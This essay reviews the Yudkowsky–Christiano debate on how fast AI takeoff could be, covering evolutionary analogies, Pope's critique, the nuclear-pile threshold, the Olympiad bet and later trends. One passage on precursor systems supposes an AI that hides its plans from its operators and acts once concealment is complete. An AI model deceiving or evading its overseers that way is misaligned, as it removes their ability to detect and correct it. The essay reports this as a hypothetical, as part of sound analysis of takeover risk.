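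However, the formula only sets a minimum for how many extra offspring a mutation brings, and doesn't directly measure how much smarter it makes anyone. Yudkowsky grants that small gains in intelligence could bring disproportionately many offspring if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed even slightly cleverest. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such disproportionate reward for being slightly better. He regards this as a modest correction. But if our ancestors competed with each other mainly through their brains, as he also believes, large rewards for small advantages seem fairly likely, and the correction could be large.

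### From evolution to engineering

Yudkowsky has to explain why AI developers would find the same path at least as easy as natural selection did. He points to the freely rotating wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times because the intermediate stages are hard to reach. Engineers can picture the whole wheel before they build any of it. He expects foresight and abstract reasoning to help in the same way with designing minds. He also thinks evolution's long head start is less intimidating because a single useful gene takes 875 generations to spread.

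He then supposes that engineers take eighty years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because nearly all of the evolution that led to human intelligence happened before *Homo erectus* appeared. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture, and he calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake". He accepts that reaching *Homo erectus* might be far easier by engineering than by evolution, and the remaining step only slightly easier, but he sees no reason to expect this difference.

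If it happened anyway, he says, he would conclude that developers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, using methods that didn't generalise, as they had already done with chess. This exception has become more important. In 2021 he described the language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", broader than that of an animal at a similar stage but lacking some of its depth. If AI is reaching human abilities by a different route, the shortness of evolution's last stretch is weaker evidence of how long AI's will be.

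Observer selection is also a problem. Even if intelligence were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would still find that it had evolved here, because there is nobody to notice on the planets where it didn't. Yudkowsky explains the effect with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten or a hundred hours on average. Nearly all of them fail. Among the few who finish, the hundred-hour locks took no longer than the ten-hour ones, because anyone who spent long on any lock ran out of time. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread about evenly over the history of life, however improbable each one was.

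The few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are too short to be one of these hard steps, and even the 50 million or so since our mouse-like ancestors probably are. The gap between spiders and lizards might contain one. Yudkowsky adds that a hard step for evolution needn't be hard for an engineer. Observer selection therefore barely weakens his argument, though the argument shows only that the last stretch of evolution didn't require an extremely unlikely event.

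### Whether the gain could happen only once

Humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, but no single human brain could have done it. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can tell each other what they have learned. Yudkowsky raises this as an objection to his own argument. The more of the gap in achievement we attribute to population, speech and writing, the less we can attribute to better brains. A species may only be able to start accumulating knowledge once. If so, we have no reason to expect a second gain of that size from an AI somewhat smarter than us.

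He considers arguments on both sides. Humans may have barely crossed the threshold, since AIs could copy a thousand Einsteins who share their thoughts perfectly. But going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. If so, it is odd that the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing did.

Another version of the objection is that a mind able to grasp things chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number thirty-seven, may eventually be able to think about anything. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a theorem to that effect explains why there are no superintelligences. Yudkowsky finds this version much weaker, because some people probably can't understand linear algebra, even though they could in principle follow instructions for simulating someone who does.

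Yudkowsky is quite willing to believe that our ancestors crossed such thresholds, but very sceptical that they crossed all the important ones. Humans are a young species, and they can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own code or carry out long calculations without error. In a sense every gain happens only once, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and he sees no reason for these gains to run out now.

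That is a good reason to expect further thresholds, but it doesn't show that any of them would matter as much as language did, or that an AI would cross it suddenly. Modern AI systems also start with an enormous amount of recorded human knowledge, so they already have some of what our ancestors gained from culture.

### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2018 essay, Christiano objects that evolution was never optimising for usefulness, and that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because they weren't selected for it. A process can steadily improve what it optimises while other qualities change abruptly, and Christiano thinks this happens all the time with human technology. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness, so he expects it to grow more smoothly. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this argument into two claims: that human progress would have been much less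 abrupt if evolution had selected for the ability to accumulate culture all along, and that AI developers will continually select for whatever makes their systems more capable.

In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which no animal evolved to do. Humans can build one with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. Since relatively few genetic changes separate us from chimpanzees, he inferred that some small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up a vast range of subjects at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by noting that evolution is different and then returning to smooth progress as the default.

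Yudkowsky is right that the example of human evolution shows what kinds of design are possible, but it doesn't show that AI developers will reach such a design before less general systems have transformed the economy. Developers who want useful systems will also be looking for changes of this kind, and may find weaker versions first.

When the two returned to the subject that November, Christiano conceded that humanity's complete victory looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own. He estimated that our nearest competitors were tens of millions of years behind. But he argued that companies, unlike species, can copy each other's successes and pool their money, and he expects large coalitions of AI developers to beat small ones.

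Christiano also had an explanation for when humans took off. He guessed that our species was smart enough to take off over a few hundred thousand years, roughly the time evolution was taking to improve our cognition noticeably. A smarter successor would have overtaken a species that needed much longer, and a less intelligent predecessor would have taken off before a species that needed much less time. On this account, takeoff starts when a species' own progress becomes about as fast as evolution's. He applies the same reasoning to AI taking over its own improvement.

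Yudkowsky then suggested thinking of species as companies. An investor in fast runners would have chosen cheetahs, because humans only became faster than cheetahs very late in their history, after they had built machines. AGI might likewise do badly at anything profitable until shortly before it takes over, and so attract little investment. Christiano replied that the important moment is when AI can replace the people who design robots, which may come long before it makes a better robot itself. Evolution has no equivalent, since early humans couldn't help natural selection design better animals. As in his argument from slightly worse systems, he expected a mediocre AGI to be speeding up research years before any takeover.

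This is a serious gap in the analogy, since our ancestors never went through anything like AI helping to improve AI.

Christiano thought that a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would beat real elephants without using tools, because brains that are good at science are much like brains that are good at moving a body. If so, AGI would be closely related to ordinary robotics. Yudkowsky found this view strange and wondered whether Christiano's whole position depended on it.

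Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also took part in the 2021 conversations, summarized the disagreement. One side thinks that evolution stumbled on the core of general reasoning, and that our ancestors then went quickly from classifying bananas to building spaceships. The other thinks that brains improved gradually until they could support culture, which then made spaceships possible. Tallinn suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether an AGI would soon stop relying on human culture and work directly from physics, or would keep working within that culture for at least a decade. A commenter on the debate pointed out that general reasoning and culture seem to have appeared in humans at about the same time, so it's hard to tell which made the spaceships possible.

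### Pope's critique and the replies

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope attributes humanity's rapid progress entirely to culture. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden burst of generality in AI that outpaces the methods for controlling it. In the opening section, Pope compares two ways a species can improve. Evolution takes one step per generation. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, but in most animals everything it has learned is lost at death. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

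Pope argues that humans took off because culture preserved what individuals learned, nearly all of which had been lost before. AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training billions of learners and discarding what they learned. AI therefore can't make a similar gain by ending that waste, and Pope concludes that we shouldn't cite human evolution at all when forecasting AI. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, either because AIs start doing AI research or because they seek out data that teaches them new skills, but he expects a smaller jump than culture gave humans.

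*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes Pope's claim that human evolution is no evidence for a sudden takeoff. If civilisation had developed through millions of years of slow, steady progress, we would surely have counted that against a sudden takeoff, so the fact that it didn't must count at least a little in favour. The *Response* also argues that AIs doing AI research are much like humans working out how to teach other humans, which is the mechanism Pope describes. It predicts vast superintelligence within years at most, compared with centuries of industry and millennia of farming, and argues that this is sharp enough. The first argument is right, though it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. As for the second, Christiano could also accept a takeoff that lasts years.

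Other critics questioned the biology. Animals already pass on some of what they learn, for instance by imitation, and monkeys have many neurons that respond both when they do something and when they see it done. The critics found it surprising that so large a gain was still available if these channels already existed. Perhaps culture itself became a new process of trial and error, through which our ancestors discovered fire, trade and symbolic language. They may already have had plenty of capacity to pass things on and needed only to find the first thing worth passing on, which could happen quite suddenly. A commenter answered that imitation is far weaker than speech and doesn't let each generation improve on the last. The critics also doubted that AI had escaped the waste Pope describes, because in 2023 GPT-4 didn't retain what a user explained to it from one conversation to the next.

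Nobody seems to know enough about the origins of culture to settle this. But Pope agrees that the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly as brains got larger and their algorithms improved, so his critique leaves Yudkowsky's evidence against diminishing returns largely intact. It does weaken the inference from that evidence to a jump in AI capabilities, because steady returns to brain improvements are just as compatible with Christiano's view, in which AI improves smoothly and very fast.

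Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to human intelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, in the online supplement to the first chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", compares two sisters. If one composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no way to say which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it is silly to insist that they are equally smart. In 2013, Yudkowsky had similarly described humans as having "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees. Comparing breadth explains how one mind can be much smarter than another without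 requiring a unit of intelligence, but it doesn't help a forecaster work out whether an AI would gain the two thousand skills together or one after another.

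## Whether general intelligence arrives by a jump, and the record since 2021

Yudkowsky thinks a small change in the design of a mind can greatly change what it can do, and that this can change its effect on the world even more. In his view, general intelligence differs in this way from ordinary performance measures, such as the speed of a chip, where a slightly better design gives a slightly better result. Christiano doubts that AI will work this way, and the two spent much of September 2021 trying to find something to bet on.

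### Thresholds and the Chicago pile

Yudkowsky's usual illustration is Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite, where the neutron level kept settling until the last pull on the rod. In a pile, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Suppose a steady source adds one neutron per generation. If *k* is 0.999, the number of neutrons climbs until losses balance the source, at

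1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000.

If *k* is 1.001, the number of neutrons keeps growing, even without the source. Over 10,000 generations, the neutrons already in the pile multiply by 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. If *k* were 0.999, almost all of them would disappear in that time.

A difference of 0.002 in *k* therefore matters enormously in the end, but the two piles look much the same at first. With the source running, they hold about 95 and 105 neutrons after 100 generations, and about 630 and 1,720 after 1,000. A pile also amplifies its source more as *k* approaches 1, by 10 times at 0.9 and 100 times at 0.99, so if *k* rises slowly, anyone watching the instruments gets plenty of warning. This is close to Christiano's picture of AI research, in which human researchers are the source and their AI tools amplify their work a little more each year. Yudkowsky's picture depends on *k* rising quickly,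 perhaps because a missing component is added that takes it from 0.9 to well above 1.

The length of a generation also matters. Yudkowsky notes that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them *k* was only 0.9946, so growth depended on these late neutrons, and the neutron level took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI could likewise make some improvements quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on more computers, while others would have to wait for new chip factories. Yudkowsky expects an explosion if the quick improvements are enough to sustain growth. He calls the opposite extreme an "intelligence fizzle", where each improvement takes exponentially more resources than the last and even a machine as clever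 as von Neumann isn't worth building.

The pile shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but we can't infer from it what *k* is for AI or how fast *k* is rising.

### Precursors that have most of the parts

Christiano's argument from slightly worse systems assumes that an AI with nearly all of the technology would have nearly all of the effect. Yudkowsky called this a "massively invalid reasoning step". An AI built on 19 of 20 crucial insights might not be 95% as capable as one built on all 20. Even if it were, it might not be able to use that capability. For example, an AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would do nothing suspicious because they would catch it, but one that could hide everything might act. Yudkowsky offered these only as possible cases to show that the inference fails, and said his view didn't depend on any one of them.

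Yudkowsky thinks regulation creates another threshold. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval still takes months, so AI might barely affect the economy until it is powerful enough to get around governments. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of another conversation that September, Shulman rejected this after going through the US economy sector by sector. Robotic factories and warehouses are legal, software development is almost unregulated, and a licensed doctor could pass on a machine's advice. Yudkowsky objected that Shulman had listed favorable factors without adding any disasters, and that the same reasoning would have led someone in early 2020 to predict a far faster rollout of Covid vaccines than happened. Shulman replied that past growth already includes the effects of a normal rate of insanity and mistakes. His answer seems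 stronger, at least for software.

Yudkowsky's favourite historical case from AI itself is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It contained little new technology and still broke the trend. Christiano, who eventually estimated the jump at about ten years of progress, attributed it to DeepMind putting a large team on a problem that had attracted very little investment. He doesn't expect such easy gains in an industry that already spends heavily. Shulman had bet on AlphaGo to win, partly because of the earlier trend and partly because it had already beaten the European champion. Yudkowsky remembered expert forecasters giving it only a 20% chance, but commenters found that two forecasting sites had put it at about 65% just before the match. The surprise had come earlier, since in 2014 Bostrom had thought that, at the current rate, programs might need another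 decade to beat the champion.

The Wright Flyer is a better example of a prototype with no predecessor that worked nearly as well. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers didn't first build an aeroplane that flew 80% slower. Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that flying became an industry along the way. He said few people were working on flight because the first version was worth so little. Soares suggested that the two men disagree about whether AI has had its equivalent of the Flyer yet. On his reading, Yudkowsky thinks it is still to come, while Christiano thinks it was AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that transformed image recognition, and that the slow work of making it commercially useful is already under way.

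Bitcoin had no predecessor a year earlier with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Yudkowsky also used Bitcoin to show why a small improvement may earn nothing. Regulators had stopped an earlier digital currency, e-gold, and only a design that could escape them succeeded. Christiano thought Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. It took about twelve years to go from practically worthless to a total value of $1 trillion, so it supports Yudkowsky's claim about precursors better than his claim about sudden effects.

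Yudkowsky's example of Steve Jobs's search for a successor drew partly on his own experience. He had spent years writing essays in the hope of producing more people like himself, and thought he had largely failed. He concluded that a leading AI project might also have few rivals close to it in ability. Shulman drew a more moderate lesson from data on incomes, market shares and innovation. He expected the leaders in a technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers, often with one clearly dominant firm. Such a lead is substantial, but may not be enough for one project to leave all the others behind.

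### What Yudkowsky's view rules out

Yudkowsky said that people who accept gradualist arguments are caught "flatfooted" by developments such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky couldn't claim these as successes unless he said beforehand what he expected. He also complained that Yudkowsky's view seemed to predict nothing crazy until the very end.

Yudkowsky replied that most of the future is hard to predict, and that he often claims only that something could happen when others say it can't. His view "permits but does not mandate" several strange years before the end. He also noted that even if progress is jumpy, most weeks will be boring. Christiano would then win a little credit nearly every week, and Yudkowsky would win it back once every year or two. This defence is reasonable, but it makes his view very hard to test, because he expects the jump he is most confident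 about to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Christiano got one quick test of their disagreement in November 2021, when Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, might falsify Christiano's view of current AI. But by the best available estimate, EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much play as the earlier program MuZero, an improvement roughly in line with recent progress, and DeepMind soon published similar results. Yudkowsky conceded the point.

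Shulman said he would be convinced that Yudkowsky's view was right if he saw huge kinks in the graphs of AI performance on programming or hard mathematics problems, caused by a single local discovery much more important than the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were more likely on his view than on Christiano's, though he didn't predict any within the next three years.

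### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

Their clearest disagreement was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six problems for the world's best school students. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, though Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and perhaps 20% to one winning a bronze or silver medal.

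Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes that Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems in 2024. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that the company's model had two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access. Yudkowsky was right about the medal, though neither model solved the remaining problem, which was much harder than the rest.

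A neutral reader can work out how much this should count. The outcome was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's (16% against 8%), so someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecast a weight of

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 67%.

This is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit, which would have moved the same reader to 52%.

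The effect on a reader's view of takeoff should be smaller, because someone could expect both an early gold medal and a slow takeoff. If people with Yudkowsky's view of takeoff would typically have given the early gold medal a 12% chance, and people with Christiano's view 10%, the result would move an undecided reader only from 50% to about 55% in favor of Yudkowsky's view. Christiano expected to move further. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than gradual scaling. But he also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer.

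AI's path to gold looks more like the gradual progress Christiano expected. AI went from solving four problems to five in a year, and two companies reached gold at about the same time. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that we can learn little about progress from the result, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do. Yudkowsky won by expecting more progress than Christiano did, and the result is weak evidence that progress was less smooth than Christiano expected.

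### Investment and income

Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to be more like trillions before takeoff, largely in the hope of future profit, and revenues to probably be in the trillions too. He argued that nobody could then repeat AlphaGo, because any newcomer would compete with an industry that had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

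By 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres for AI. That is well short of trillions a year, and it covers buildings and chips as well as research. But several years of such spending add up to the kind of investment that Christiano thought would rule out another jump like AlphaGo. Revenue from AI is still far below the trillions he had in mind.

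This is probably Christiano's best result. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI from earning enough to attract such sums, and it didn't. But about an hour after calling Christiano's scenario prohibited, he also wrote that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research, and the system that ended the world might still be a strange prototype from outside that work. The spending is evidence against his economic views, but it doesn't rule out such a prototype.

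Christiano did worse at predicting who would profit. He predicted that Nvidia couldn't keep its large markup on AI chips, but its margins rose, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Yudkowsky made no opposing forecast, so he gets no credit for Christiano's mistake.

They also discussed revenue from coding tools, such as OpenAI's Codex, which was then new. Christiano imagined Codex's revenue growing to less than $10 million a year and then doubling annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives only $160 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of $1 billion within six months of its public release.

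Christiano's illustrative curve was thus much too low. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. That is consistent with what happened, but it would have been equally consistent with the opposite. Claude Code's growth looks like a jump for that one product, but less like one for the industry, since other companies had been selling coding assistants for years.

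### Automating AI research

Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large speedup in programming well before any takeover. He thought AI would at some point double the pace of the whole field, and that further doublings would follow, each faster than the last. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. He also thought a powerful prototype might appear before earlier versions had automated much research, either because they weren't useful enough or because large companies hadn't adopted them.

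Google DeepMind reported an early example in May 2025. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on the company's Gemini language models, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

AI began by improving AI in small ways, as Christiano said it would, and a leading company was already using it to do so. A saving of 1% is far less than a doubling of the pace of research. Even an agent that could do half the tasks might not double a team's output if people still had to do the slowest ones. For the same reason, progress could speed up abruptly when AI masters the last few kinds of task, which would fit Yudkowsky's view. His more specific expectation about AI doing *all* of the research is still untested.

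### World output

World output has so far stayed close to its trend. The International Monetary Fund's October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* forecast growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026.

Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until shortly before the world ends. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before then, and his output-doubling test requires several years of even faster growth. Neither said growth would speed up this much by 2026, so the figures fit both views. But if AI keeps getting more capable without growth speeding up, they will become harder for Christiano to explain. Yudkowsky also said that spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. That hasn't happened either, but Christiano didn't expect it until after humanity had faced the main danger.

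### Capability trends

The two best-known measures of AI progress have started rising faster. METR found in March 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. It was a real break from the earlier trends, and extrapolating from them would have underestimated later progress.

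The speedup doesn't look much like the kink Shulman described. Several companies reached the faster pace within months of each other, and it continued through a series of models. But the measures are becoming less informative. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of the available tasks.

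Christiano has acknowledged that the Olympiad question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get. He had earlier described GPT-3's abilities as shallow and expected the core of generality to lie elsewhere, so scaling has gone further without that core than he expected, unless the labs have already found part of it.

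Another decade of useful but unthreatening AI would not have surprised Yudkowsky much. When Christiano asked him about that possibility in 2021, he said he could imagine self-driving cars, a much better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in artificial companions, all without AGI. He added that the decisive system might begin with no big jump on existing tasks and then improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring. Christiano predicts smooth progress on benchmarks, but Yudkowsky's view also allows it until AI starts to improve itself quickly.
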